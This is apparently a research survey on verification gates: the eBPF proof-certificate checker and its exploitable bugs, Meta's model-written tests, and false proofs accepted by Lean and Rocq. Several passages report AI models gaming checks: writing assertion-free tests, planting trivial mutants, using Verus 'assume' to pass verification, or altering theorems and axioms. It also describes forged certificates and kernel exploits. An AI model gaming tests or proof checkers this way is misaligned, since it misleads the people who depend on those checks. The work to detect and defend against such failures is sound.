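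The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) instead uses the division of work that Sun and Su described, with an untrusted solver outside the kernel and a proof checker inside it. Sun (2025) proposed it to the kernel's developers in a set of patches titled *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement*. When the verifier is about to reject a program, the framework does the following:

1. The verifier works backwards to find the instructions that affect the value in question.
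2. It goes through those instructions again and writes down exact formulas instead of ranges.
3. From these it builds a *refinement condition*, which states that the program reaches this point and the safety check fails.
4. It sends the condition to an SMT solver outside the kernel, which tries to prove that no values satisfy it.
5. A checker inside the kernel checks the proof, and the verifier carries on with what it has learned.

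For the buffer, the condition is that 0 ≤ *s* ≤ 800 and *s* + (800 − *s*) > 800. The solver's proof has 33 steps and is 852 bytes long. Twenty of the steps only remove conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. The rest show that *s* + (800 − *s*) equals 800, which contradicts the condition that it is greater than 800. The verifier then accepts the second write.

The kernel itself generates the condition to be proved, just as the host in proof-carrying code computes its own safety predicate. The checker tests each step of a proof against one of 50 rules. It has about 5,000 lines of code, compared with more than 500,000 in the solver.

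With the framework, the verifier accepted 403 of 512 programs it had previously rejected. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in under about three seconds. Proofs can be long even when the argument is simple. In Sun's example, the solver used 715 steps to show that a number which can only be 0 or −134 is never −136.

The 512 programs are less varied than they might seem. Sun's collection had 1,588 files, many of them compiled from the same source code with different compiler settings. Sun explained on the kernel mailing list that the 512 were left after removing files that the verifier had analysed in the same way as others. The 79% success rate therefore comes from one collection of awkward cases and may not hold for rejected programs in general.

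Proof-Carrying BPF, a variant by two of Keel's three developers, produces the proofs earlier. The compiler runs its own copy of the verifier, obtains the proofs the kernel will need, and stores them in the program file, but the kernel still has to check them.

### A proposal without a verdict

Sun posted the patches in November 2025 as a request for comments and limited the feature to privileged users. Starovoitov (2025), one of the maintainers, replied eight days later with questions, and wrote, "This is not a review yet." He had looked through many of the failures and found lots of them similar, so he asked which gaps in the verifier they revealed beyond the three examples in Sun's paper. If there were only a few gaps, developers could presumably close them and do without a proof checker.

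Sun replied with further examples and argued that small improvements to the verifier would not fix several of them. In one, the program has checked that a number is not 6, but the verifier doesn't record this and later explores a path on which the number is 6. The verifier could record such facts by splitting its analysis in two at each comparison, but it would then have more cases to explore. Sun conceded that many of the failures had similar causes.

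The archived thread ends there, without a formal review, a stated objection or a decision to merge. Cai and colleagues had to apply the framework as separate patches to the versions of Linux they used, the latest being the first release candidate of Linux 7.0. The framework is a working proposal, and nothing in this record shows that Linux has adopted it.

Sun justified adding 5,000 lines to the kernel by arguing that they are simple. Each rule is independent, so a developer can add one without breaking the others and understand it without understanding the rest.

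### Thirteen bugs in the checker

Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in this checker while writing a mathematically precise version of it.

| Class | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Steps accepted without a check | 1 | The checker records any equation it receives, such as *y* + 1 = *y* |
| Unsound rules | 6 | A rule ignores the fact that large products wrap around |
| Missing checks on the kind of data | 4 | A rule meant for true-or-false statements also accepts numbers |
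| Memory errors | 2 | A search writes past the end of its array |

The bug in the first row made the checker accept two kinds of step without checking them. The first was algebraic simplification, including the step in the buffer proof which says that *s* + (800 − *s*) is 800, the fact the verifier had been missing. The second was any step that used a rewriting rule missing from the checker's table. The solver labels these steps with the number 0, and the checker accepted them with a warning in the log. Rejecting them would have meant rejecting many correct proofs, so a wish to avoid false rejections may have led to a false acceptance. On 361 of Sun's files, 7.2% of all proof steps went unchecked.

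One of the unsound rules simplifies the comparison *y* × *a* < *x* × *a* by replacing it with three conditions: *y* and *x* differ, *a* is not zero, and *y* < *x* exactly when *a* is positive. The rule is correct for ordinary whole numbers but fails for signed 8-bit numbers, which can't exceed 127. If *y* is 64, *x* is 0 and *a* is 2, the product 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The original comparison becomes −128 < 0, which is true, but the rule replaces it with a false statement, because *a* is positive and 64 is not less than 0.

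Since any claim follows from a falsehood, the researchers could use this rule to build a 13-step certificate that "refutes" every possible condition, including one that is always true. An attacker could use the certificate to make the verifier treat a failing safety check as one that can never fail.

They also tried forged certificates in a running kernel, using a different unsound rule. They replaced the solver's proofs for two of the framework's example programs with forgeries, and the kernel loaded both programs. Both programs were safe, since the solver had genuine proofs for them, so the test did not put an unsafe program into the kernel. But such a forgery never uses the condition it is supposed to refute, so it should work as well for a program that overruns its buffer. The restriction to privileged users limits who could try this.

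The memory errors are dangerous even when the proof is invalid. One search has room for 64 entries but checks for a limit of 128, so a deeply nested formula makes it overwrite neighbouring memory, including the function's return address. A common compiler protection detects this and halts the machine. Without that protection, the attacker chooses which address the kernel jumps to next. In another case, the checker correctly rejects a bad step and then crashes while printing the error message.

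Some of the bugs undermine the claim that the rules are independent. One rule could produce the statement that two lists are different, and another could produce the statement that the same two lists are equal, although the proof format forbids both statements. Neither bug seems harmful alone, but together they could let a certificate refute "*x* equals *y*", which is often true. A reviewer who read the rules one at a time could easily miss this.

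Sun had tested the checker on real proofs and found no memory errors, but those proofs came from an honest solver, which would not normally output the statement *y* + 1 = *y* or a formula nested 65 levels deep. Special J's false rule went undetected for the same reason. Cai and colleagues found two of the 13 bugs when they failed to prove a rule sound, and two more only by feeding the checker millions of damaged certificates. They found the rest by comparing the code with their specification, in some cases with help from the damaged certificates.

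Unlike a second monitor, the new checker can make the gate weaker. A safety check now passes if either the verifier's own analysis or a certificate supports it, so the gate has the false acceptances of both. A bug in any line of the new checker can let in a program that the old verifier would have rejected.

### A checker that comes with a proof

The researchers built Keel, a replacement that reads the same certificates. They first wrote the checker as a mathematical function in Lean and proved it sound. The proof shows that every statement the checker records is true for all values that satisfy the kernel's condition. This holds at the start, when the checker has recorded nothing, and each of the 50 rules preserves it. So if the checker records "false", no values can satisfy the condition.

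The kernel can't run Lean, so they wrote the checker again in a small subset of C that they had defined inside Lean, and proved that this version accepts a certificate only if the first one does. A short program then prints it as ordinary C. Keel has three guarantees, which hold for every certificate, however malicious:

- It accepts a certificate only if no values satisfy the kernel's condition.
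- It never makes an invalid memory access or performs any other operation that C leaves undefined, and it frees all the memory it uses.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of the input.

Without the third guarantee, an attacker could freeze the machine with a small certificate that takes years to check. Keel starts with a time budget and a memory budget, deducts from them before doing any work that depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either runs out.

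Although Keel is stricter than the original checker, it accepted all 1,522 certificates that the original accepted from the 1,891 in Sun's collection, plus 16 more valid ones. With either checker, the kernel loaded the same 1,226 of 1,588 program files and rejected the other 362. Keel rejected the forgeries. It also processed 64 million damaged certificates without crashing, hanging or leaking memory.

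Keel was also 1.3 times faster overall and 2.0 times faster on the slowest 1.4% of certificates, mainly because it stores each formula once and can compare formulas by their positions. Users would not notice the speedup because the solver and verifier take nearly all of the time needed to load a program. Keel uses slightly more memory, 13 kilobytes for a typical certificate compared with 10 kilobytes.

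It also makes the checker safer to extend. The rewriting rules sit in a table, and one general proof covers any table whose entries are all sound. The researchers added 13 rules that the original lacked, and they did not change any C functions. Each rule and its proof took a median of 35 lines of Lean. A developer who wants fewer false rejections can add a rule, and Lean will reject its proof if the rule is false.

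### What the proof cost, and what it leaves out

Keel's C code has 6,616 lines. The proofs that connect it to the Lean version and bound its running time take more than 65,000 lines, and the Lean version and its soundness proof take about 20,000 more. Until recently, few teams could have written that much proof for one component of a kernel. Cai and colleagues designed the system and chose the theorems, and used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop the proofs. They don't rely on the models being right, because Lean checks every proof. Keel is therefore a safety artifact that models helped to write and that passed a mechanical check.

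The models also helped with parts that no proof fully covers, such as the 268-line program that prints the C code. The researchers compared the compiled code with its definition in Lean on all 1,891 certificates and on 16,770 runs in which they made memory requests fail, and the results always matched. These tests are good evidence but not proof. The trusted base also includes the definitions of machine arithmetic and of the C subset, the description of the kernel functions that Keel calls, the C compiler, and Lean's proof kernel.

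The largest trusted component is the eBPF verifier, which determines what has to be proved and, like the generator in proof-carrying code, could get this wrong. The verifier also makes most of its decisions without a certificate, so a mistake in its own analysis can still let in a malicious program.

Some researchers would therefore move most of the verifier's work out of the kernel. A 2021 proposal at the Linux Plumbers Conference would have frozen the kernel's part and had every program arrive with a proof of safety. According to Cai and colleagues, the proofs were very large and the project ended. *VEP* (2025) instead has programmers annotate their source code, and checks the compiled result with a small proof checker. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes a prototype in which the certificate supplies facts such as loop invariants and the kernel only confirms them.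 The prototype handles a subset of eBPF programs so far.

Fink identifies the safety policy as a central problem. Today the rules about what a program may do are spread through the verifier's code. A proof-based system needs them written down in a form that both the proof generator and the checker can use. They must cover every instruction, every kernel function a program may call and every resource it may hold. Developers would have to revise the policy whenever the kernel's interfaces change, and Fink leaves open whether they could keep it up to date.

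## Model-written tests in production at Meta

The Linux kernel has rules for what an eBPF program may do, but most application code has no precise statement of what it must do. A team that wants to adopt model-written tests can therefore often check them only against the current program. Meta has checked tests this way on its own apps since late 2023, and its engineers have published results for three systems, each with a different rule for which tests to keep.

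### Four filters and what survived them

Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta*, describe TestGen-LLM, which extended the tests that engineers had already written for parts of Instagram and Facebook. A model received the existing tests for a class (a unit of code that groups related functions), usually along with the class itself, and proposed more. The tool kept a new test only if it did four things:

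1. It compiled with the rest of the app.
2. It passed on the current code.
3. It passed on every one of five runs, because a test that fails at random wastes engineers' time.
4. It ran at least one line of code that no existing test ran.

In a trial on 86 classes, the models produced at least one test that compiled for 75% of the classes, one that also passed reliably for 57%, and one that met all four conditions for 25%. The success rate per attempt was far lower, at about 4% (1,321 of 32,531) over three events in late 2023. Newer models still need such filters. *How well LLM-based test generation techniques perform with newer LLM versions?* (2026) reports that only about half of the tests from a plain prompt passed.

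Engineers then reviewed the tests that passed the mechanical checks and accepted 73% of them. At the largest event, where nobody had prepared them for model-written tests, the engineers accepted 144 of 280 and never reviewed 61.

Some of the rejected tests show what the filters missed. One called a half-written function and contained no assertion, the statement that makes a test fail when a result is wrong. The model had left a note to add one later. The test still passed all four filters because it ran lines that no other test had run.

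### What a "must pass" filter keeps

When a new test fails, either the code is wrong or the test asserts the wrong answer, and TestGen-LLM had no way to determine which. Alshahwan and colleagues judged a wrong assertion more likely, so the tool discarded every failing test. The surviving tests therefore check that the code keeps its current behavior, including its bugs. Suppose the hospital's sorting function drops repeated urgency numbers. The filter discards a test asserting that [3, 1, 3] becomes [1, 3, 3], even though that test exposes the bug. It keeps a test asserting that the result is [1, 3], which then fails once someone fixes the function.

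Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often models write each kind of test. They gave 11 models 318 faulty methods from real Java projects and, separately, the repaired versions, then ran every test on both versions.

| Kind of test | Model saw the faulty code | Model saw the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Expects the bug (passes on faulty code, fails on repaired) | 3.84% | 0.46% |
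| Exposes the bug (fails on faulty code, passes on repaired) | 2.98% | 8.51% |

In one case, a method meant to compare the contents of two pieces of text wrongly treated them as different if they were stored in different formats. A model that saw this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer.

A "must pass" filter on the faulty code would keep every test in the first row and discard every test in the second. On average, a model wrote about 3,540 tests from faulty code. The filter would keep 2,181 of them, including 138 that expect the bug. It would discard about 1,360, of which only 104, or about one in 13, expose the bug. This low rate explains why a company with no time to inspect failures discards failing tests.

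A more capable model may not help. The models that wrote the most tests exposing the bug when given repaired code also tended to write the most tests expecting the bug when given faulty code (correlation 0.90). Hiding the code did help. When Zhao and colleagues had a model describe what the method was meant to do and then write tests from that description alone, the share of tests that exposed the bug rose to 4.50% and the share that expected it fell to 2.69%. Supplying the description alongside the code made little difference. Even with the code hidden, a "must pass" filter would discard all of the extra tests that expose bugs.

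### Planting a fault that the test must catch

Meta's second system, ACH, replaced the coverage requirement with a mutant. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, applied it to privacy. Meta's *LLMs are the key to mutation testing and better compliance* (2025) gives the example of a fault that shows messages to the wrong audience. ACH works in four steps:

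1. A model reads a class, its tests and a description of a past privacy fault, and writes a mutant with a similar fault.
2. ACH keeps the mutant if it compiles and passes all the existing tests, which means that none of them notices the fault.
3. A model judges whether the mutant really behaves differently from the original.
4. A model writes a new test, which ACH keeps only if it passes reliably on the original and fails on the mutant.

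From 10,795 classes, ACH produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. It classified 4,660 of these as real changes in behaviour and generated 571 tests.

The third step deals with *equivalent mutants*, whose code differs from the original but behaves identically. No program can recognise them all. Foster and colleagues checked 381 mutants by hand and found 137 equivalent. When the model called a mutant equivalent or was unsure, it was right 79% of the time (its precision), but it caught only 47% of the equivalent ones (its recall). Many mutants only added a comment announcing a bug, which could mislead the judging model. After a simple program stripped added comments and removed mutants identical to the original, precision rose to 95% and recall to 96%. Foster and colleagues attribute these high figures to most of the mutants being easy to judge.

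The judging model's mistakes can't let a bad test through, because only the fourth step admits tests, and it relies on running them. If the model misses an equivalent mutant, ACH wastes computing time trying to write a test that passes on one version and fails on another that behaves the same way. If it wrongly discards a real mutant, ACH loses a possible test.

Engineers reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 73%, the same rate as for TestGen-LLM. They judged only 36% of the tests they scored to be definitely or possibly relevant to privacy, and accepted many others because they covered an awkward case or ran untested code. WhatsApp's engineers rated slightly more of their tests relevant than Messenger's did (39% against 33%) but accepted far fewer (56% against 90%), which Foster and colleagues attribute to team culture. The acceptance rate therefore shows that engineers were willing to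 keep the tests, but it is weak evidence that the tests prevent privacy faults.

In both systems, people rejected about a quarter of the tests they reviewed, all of which had passed every mechanical filter. The models also had no incentive to deceive the reviewers. A model that exploits tests, as some have done in experiments, could pass TestGen-LLM's filters with tests that contain no assertions. ACH would be harder to fool, but the same model writes both the mutant and the test, so it could plant a trivial fault and write a test that catches it.

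### Coverage and mutation as admission rules

Of ACH's 571 tests, 277 ran no new lines of code, so a coverage rule would have discarded them even though each caught a fault that every existing test missed. They run lines that existing tests already run, but with different data or more careful checks of the results. Foster and colleagues also compared ACH with TestGen-LLM, which produced tests for 32% of classes, against ACH's 5.3%. TestGen-LLM's tests caught 2.4% of the mutants, and ACH's caught 15%. The comparison favours ACH, which wrote its tests for those mutants, but it shows that running more code can leave particular faults undetected. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) found a similar gap between coverage and fault detection on real Python bugs. Model-written tests and general-purpose human tests had nearly the same coverage, but the model's tests, written with extra context retrieved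 for it, detected faults four times as often.

Coverage can still help a team choose a model, but it is a poor guide for choosing among tests from one model, which is what an admission rule usually has to do. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) analysed 101,123 model-written tests for the same 318 methods. When the models worked from correct code, those whose tests had higher average branch coverage also tended to catch more mutants (correlation 0.82). But among samples of test suites from a single model, coverage correlated only weakly with finding real bugs (typically below 0.2).

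Neither coverage nor mutation testing works well when the code may already be faulty. Zhao and colleagues found that coverage did not reliably indicate whether tests expose the bug in such code, and they considered mutation testing inapplicable. Mutation testing starts from tests that all pass on the original program, so it excludes any test that has found a fault there. ACH has the same limitation because each of its tests must pass on the current code. If that code already leaks messages, ACH can at best guard against other leaks.

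### Tests that must fail

*Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta, 2025) calls tests like those from TestGen-LLM and ACH *hardening* tests. A hardening test passes on the current version of the code and would rightly fail on some faulty future version. A *catching* test fails on the current version, and it is useful if it fails because the code is wrong.

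A program can verify most of what defines a hardening test. It can run the test to confirm that it passes, and ACH's mutant is an example of a future fault that the test would catch. But Harman and colleagues have engineers check whether the test *should* pass. In their example, a new product's list of suppliers should start out empty, and a test checks this with the Python expression "not locs". That expression is also true if a bug has left the program with no list at all, so the test passes on faulty code.

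The corresponding "must fail" filter on catching tests would be useless by itself, because it would admit every test with a wrong expectation, including one that fails on all possible programs. Somebody who knows what the code is meant to do has to decide whether the failure reveals a fault.

Meta's third system writes catching tests for code changes that engineers are about to merge. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of generating tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one. Only 231 of 22,126 tests did both. The best method had a model infer the purpose of a change, list what could go wrong, write a mutant of the old version for each risk, and write tests to catch those mutants. On the actual change, 6.4% of these tests failed, compared with about 1% of the hardening tests that TestGen-LLM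 and ACH wrote for the old version.

Most of the failures were false alarms, because engineers usually change behaviour on purpose. Fixed rules and a panel of models sorted the failures. One rule dismisses a test that requires the code to call a function a certain number of times, since a harmless rewrite could change that number. Another flags any change in behaviour when the engineer meant only to tidy the code. Using the models' scores cut the number of failures that people had to review by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe this discarded no real faults, but they acknowledge that the models' 98% precision on false alarms means little when nearly every failure is a false alarm.

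People chose which of the remaining failures to report and contacted 41 engineers about them. Eight engineers (19.5%) confirmed a real fault, and four of those faults would have caused serious failures in production. Harman and colleagues had earlier proposed a cautious target of at least 80% correct alarms, which they were fairly sure would be high enough for most applications. The much lower rate was tolerable here because engineers did not have to read a test. They only had to answer a question, such as whether a value that used to be true should now be false, and dismissing a false alarm took a few minutes at most.

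The 19.5% success rate comes from a process that included human selection and was applied to changes that another system had already flagged as risky. It does not show how well the automatic part would perform alone, or how many faults went unnoticed. But a bad test can do little harm. According to Meta (2026), catching tests never join the permanent collection, so a mistaken one only takes up some of an engineer's time.

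### When an agent writes both the code and the tests

At Meta, engineers could answer questions about what a change was for. Such answers are harder to get when an AI agent writes the program, writes the tests and reports that the work is ready. Sion and April propose that the agent's own tests should never count as evidence for release. Instead, a separate verifier would write tests from the specification before seeing the program, then read the program and add more tests. The agent would receive examples of failures but never the tests.

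They tried this on three small web services, with 46 deliberate faults to detect and five runs per service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built every service correctly in every run, but its own tests detected only 85.1% of the faults. A fresh copy of the same model, acting as verifier, detected 95.4%. The builder had handled some subtle cases correctly without testing them. For example, a retried payment must not charge a user twice, even if the user has logged in again. The builder's code met this requirement, but its tests would not have failed if a later edit had violated it.

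GPT-5.5, a verifier from another company, detected 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests did. The comparison covers only one pair of models, so the result could reflect GPT-5.5's ability at the task rather than the value of using a different provider. Correlated errors were also less of a problem here than they might be elsewhere, because the builder had understood the specification but overlooked some tests.

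Verifiers that read the program from the start did slightly better than those that never saw it (93.7% against 90.6%). This is compatible with the finding that hiding code helps, because these programs were correct, whereas the code that misled models in the Java experiments was faulty. A team that doesn't know whether its code is correct can follow Sion and April's order and finalize the first set of tests before the verifier sees any code.

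The verifier's tests performed badly as an automatic gate. Requiring the program to pass all of them blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 runs. Many of the blocks came from a bug in the researchers' test runner, which called some tests without the inputs they needed. In one run, the builder diagnosed the bug and refused to change its code. With the bug fixed, the gate still blocked 8 correct programs. Only 0.7% of the verifier's tests were actually wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a release. The builder never produced a faulty program, so the study could not measure how often the gate would have stopped one.

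## Cases in which proof assistants accepted false proofs

Proofs avoid the gaps that let faulty programs pass a set of tests, but Keel's safety guarantees and LARK's certificates depend on Lean to check them. Lean is itself a program, and a parser, a compiler and other tools process each claim before it reaches the proof kernel. People and models have got false claims accepted at several of these stages.

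### A shortcut that spread through its own examples

*AlphaVerus* (2024) describes a system that used Llama 3.1 70B to translate programs from Dafny into Rust, with specifications and proofs for the verifier Verus. In each round, the model wrote many translations and the system kept some that Verus accepted. Because the model started with only a handful of Verus programs to imitate, the system put a random selection of the kept translations in the model's prompt as examples for later rounds.

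Verus has a command, "assume", that makes it accept a statement without proof. If the hospital's faulty sorting function assumed something false, it would pass even against a perfect specification. When the researchers ran the system without its filters, the model assumed a falsehood more and more often. Programs that did this always passed and became examples, which led the model to write more like them. The shortcut spread without any training of the model's weights, because the procedure kept every program that passed.

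The full system used three filters:

1. A fixed program searched each translation for known bypasses and trivial preconditions.
2. A model compared the translation with the Dafny original several times, and the system rejected it if enough of these comparisons found a mismatch.
3. Another model saw only the specification and tried to satisfy it with a trivial program, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepted the trivial program, the system discarded the translation.

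The third filter could catch the specification that requires only sorted output, because the empty list satisfies it. Over the whole run, the system collected 247 translations and 579 pairs of a specification and a program that exploited it. One specification can have many exploits, so 579 is not the number of bad specifications. A specification may also be weak even if the model finds no exploit.

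*AutoVerus* (2024) gave GPT-4o a narrower task. People supplied the program and specification, and the model added only the proof. A tool called Lynette deletes the proof annotations from the model's file and checks that the remaining program matches the original. It also compares the preconditions and postconditions, and searches for commands that accept claims without proof. Because Lynette checks the parsed program instead of the raw text, it should detect if a model has turned a condition into a comment.

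### Checking that the theorem is still the same

A search for bypasses doesn't help if the model has quietly changed what it is supposed to prove. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, prevent this by generating the statements again. In their language, people write only specifications, and a translator turns these into Dafny statements with empty bodies for a model to fill in. When the model has finished, the gate does the following:

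1. It translates the specification again, so the model gains nothing by editing the earlier translation.
2. It searches the model's file for four pieces of text that could introduce unproved claims, including "assume" and the marker for an axiom.
3. It checks that every statement appears in the file word for word, with only the body filled in.
4. It runs the Dafny verifier.

Djinnlang also has an unusual defence against weak specifications. For each function, the model must prove that, for every valid input, exactly one output satisfies the specification. The specification that requires only sorted output fails, because for the input [3, 1, 2] it allows both [1, 2, 3] and the empty list. This test needs no reference specification or examples, but the only weak specifications it detects are those that allow more than one output for some input. "Always return the empty list" would pass, because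 it allows only one output for each input.

The requirement also does not cover speed. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT 6 Astra each proved all 256 statements for three test programs, but on the hardest Sudoku puzzles, Claude's optimised program took 0.13 seconds and GPT's took 47.8 seconds. Henniger and colleagues warn that a model could deliberately write code that is slow on particular inputs.

*ProsaBuddy* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter audit for proofs in Rocq. Its agents prove theorems about whether real-time systems meet their deadlines. An agent could cheat by changing the theorem, weakening a definition the theorem uses, or adding an axiom, so the audit compares everything outside the proof with a stored copy. The only changes it allows there are added imports from two trusted libraries. Inside the proof, it permits only types of command that advance the proof or look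 something up. This restriction can reject valid proofs, but it can also block bypasses that the designers didn't foresee, which Djinnlang's search for listed bypasses would miss.

The audit relies on more than the Rocq proof kernel. The kernel checks the finished proof, but the audit reads the source text. To conclude that the source text matches the proof, Liu and colleagues also have to trust the compiler, the libraries, the commands that build proofs, the tool that parses the file, and their own script. They run the audit in a separate process so that an agent can't interfere with it, but they have not proved the audit sound.

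Lean can list the axioms that a finished proof depends on. Most proofs use some or all of three standard axioms. If a proof is unfinished, the list includes an additional axiom that marks the gap. SafeVerify, a tool made by Lean users, adds further checks. According to an October 2025 message in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025), it confirms that a submitted theorem matches a reference version, that the proof passes when replayed, and that it uses only permitted axioms.

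Even this combination can fail. Another thread in the Zulip Chat Archive contains a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that passed SafeVerify and a second checking tool by sending the kernel a malformed definition. Its axiom list showed only one axiom, a standard one. The user who posted it doubted whether this counted as a soundness bug, since it involved deliberate tampering with Lean's internal state, but pointed out that someone could in principle have used the proof to claim a cash bounty. A gate that checks the output of an untrusted model has to guard against such tampering.

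Jason Rute had argued in May 2025, also in the Zulip Chat Archive, for a checker that people could safely use on AI-generated proofs and bounty claims. He wanted Lean's developers to treat any failure in it as seriously as a bug in the kernel. Lean now has such a tool, Comparator, which compares a submitted theorem with a trusted statement of it. It also checks an exported copy of the proof in a separate process, out of reach of any code that ran while Lean was building the proof. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) calls Comparator the recommended way to check possibly dishonest proofs.

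### Fermat's Last Theorem through the compiler

Some proofs require long calculations, such as checking thousands of cases. Lean's kernel can do these by following each definition, which is slow. A user can instead have Lean compile and run the calculation and accept the result. This is much faster, but the proof then depends on the compiled code matching the definitions.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, security researchers at Trail of Bits report that a Lean function for extracting part of a text did not match its definition when compiled. If a program requests one byte from a position enormously far past the end of the text, the definition gives an empty result, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove by ordinary evaluation that the result was empty, and by compiled evaluation that it wasn't. Deriving Fermat's Last Theorem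 from that contradiction took only a few more lines, whereas Anthropic's genuine formal proof takes 13 million.

The proof kernel had no bug in this case. Lean records the use of compiled code as an extra axiom, and the axiom list for the false proof included it alongside the three standard ones. A gate that checked only whether Lean reported an error would have accepted the proof, while one that permits only the standard axioms would have rejected it. The stricter gate would also reject legitimate proofs that rely on compiled calculations.

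The researchers found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to test a code review method. It affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, released in August 2026. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report, and made the compiled function match its definition five days after the report.

### The "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

A bug in the kernel itself is more serious, because the axiom list may show nothing unusual. In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for such bugs and found seven proofs of False, a statement that should have no proof, in Rocq, but none in Lean's official kernel. The result for Lean held for only four months.

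On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1, which fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug let a malicious *metaprogram* get any theorem accepted. A metaprogram is code that runs while Lean processes a file, usually to construct proofs automatically. The malicious metaprogram had to run in the same process as the kernel, and the Lean Language Reference notes that malicious code running there already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

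Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds one. Starting from 3, repeating this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians have suspected for nearly a century that every positive starting number eventually leads to 1. Kumar had produced his proof with AI assistance. It had no marked gaps, and Lean accepted it.

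On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the proof to a small proof of False, which showed that the problem was in Lean and did not depend on the conjecture. The developers posted a fix an hour after his report. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, explained the bug in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The bug concerned *inductive types*, which define a kind of data by listing the ways to build it. A list of numbers, for example, is either empty or a number followed by another list. When the definition of one type uses another type in a certain way, Lean's kernel creates an auxiliary definition. The kernel left some parameters out of this definition because they seemed to have no effect there, so it never checked them. A malformed expression in one of those positions could lead to a proof of False.

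An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads the file checks the same expressions first. A metaprogram could skip that check by sending a definition straight to the kernel. The mistake was in the kernel's code, not in the logic it implements. Unlike the previous week's bug, it could still be exploited after Lean exported the proof, so it also affected Comparator. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that an attacker could have used the bug to prove any theorem.

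### Why an independent checker accepted it too

Lean can export a proof as data, so other programs can check it. The main such program is *nanoda*, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Its code is separate from the official kernel's, and it checked the expressions that the official kernel skipped. But a week-old version of nanoda also accepted the Collatz proof.

According to the *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, that version of nanoda had an unrelated bug. It failed to verify a name in one kind of expression, and the proof put an expression of that kind where the official kernel did not check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before the Lean bug was reported. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were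 found around the same time because models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed a different bug in each of two programs, and that users just have to keep both programs up to date. This is a fair reading of the July case. If a gate accepts a proof only when both checkers do, adding the second checker can't admit a proof that the first would have rejected. (In the Linux proposal it could, because passing either check was enough.) But the same proof shows that such a gate protects less against a producer that searches for bugs than against random errors, because such a producer can construct a proof that exploits bugs in both checkers.

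The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists five definite soundness bugs, including the two from July. Two of the five bugs affected people who used Comparator without an external checker such as nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from 21 August, lists more. The table compares the Collatz bug with three of the bugs in these lists.

| Bug | Lean's official kernel | Nanoda |
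|---|---|---|
| Skips some expressions in a type definition (July) | Accepted a false proof | Old version accepted it through a separate bug |
| Mistakes a statement for ordinary data (August) | Accepted a false proof | Accepted the same proof |
| Remembers comparisons incorrectly (August) | Accepted false proofs | Rejected them |
| Corrupts memory when a counter overflows (August) | Vulnerable | Not affected |

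The second row is the main evidence against relying on two checkers. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as interchangeable, so it has to restrict what a program can extract from one. To enforce this, the kernel must determine whether an expression is a statement. When the official kernel couldn't determine this, it returned "no" instead of reporting an error, and so skipped the restriction. One false proof exploited this flaw in both checkers, so their independent authorship did not help. The checker for Linux similarly accepted steps that used rules missing from its table.

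In the third row, the kernel was storing its results about whether two expressions were equal. If it had confirmed that A equals B and that B equals C, it treated A and C as equal. Because the kernel's equality test sometimes fails to confirm equalities that are true, the same comparison could give different results depending on what the kernel had compared earlier. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found this bug with the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then wrote two different exploits for it, both of which Nanoda caught.

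### The Lean Kernel Arena

After the Collatz episode, Lean's developers said they would invest in more checkers and more testing. The Lean Kernel Arena, which already existed, runs many checkers on the same collection of valid and invalid proofs. It had five checkers in February 2026 (Zulip Chat Archive, 2026) and 36 entries by late November, including one written in COBOL and one in the typesetting language TeX.

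The Arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed. In the November standings, the official kernel, nanoda and a third checker, lean4lean, rejected all 97 invalid proofs, while several newer checkers accepted at least one. Of the 150 valid proofs, the official kernel accepted all, nanoda 148 and lean4lean 143, so requiring all three to accept a proof would exclude a few valid ones.

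Many of the invalid proofs are based on past bugs, and one uses the bug in how the kernel stored comparisons. According to the Lean Kernel Arena's page for that test, official versions from 4.28.0 to 4.33.0 accepted the proof, so the bug had been present for several releases before anyone reported it. A perfect score in the Arena therefore shows that a checker is free of the known bugs, but it may still have others. The official kernel could have passed every test in the collection in June and still accepted the Collatz proof in July.

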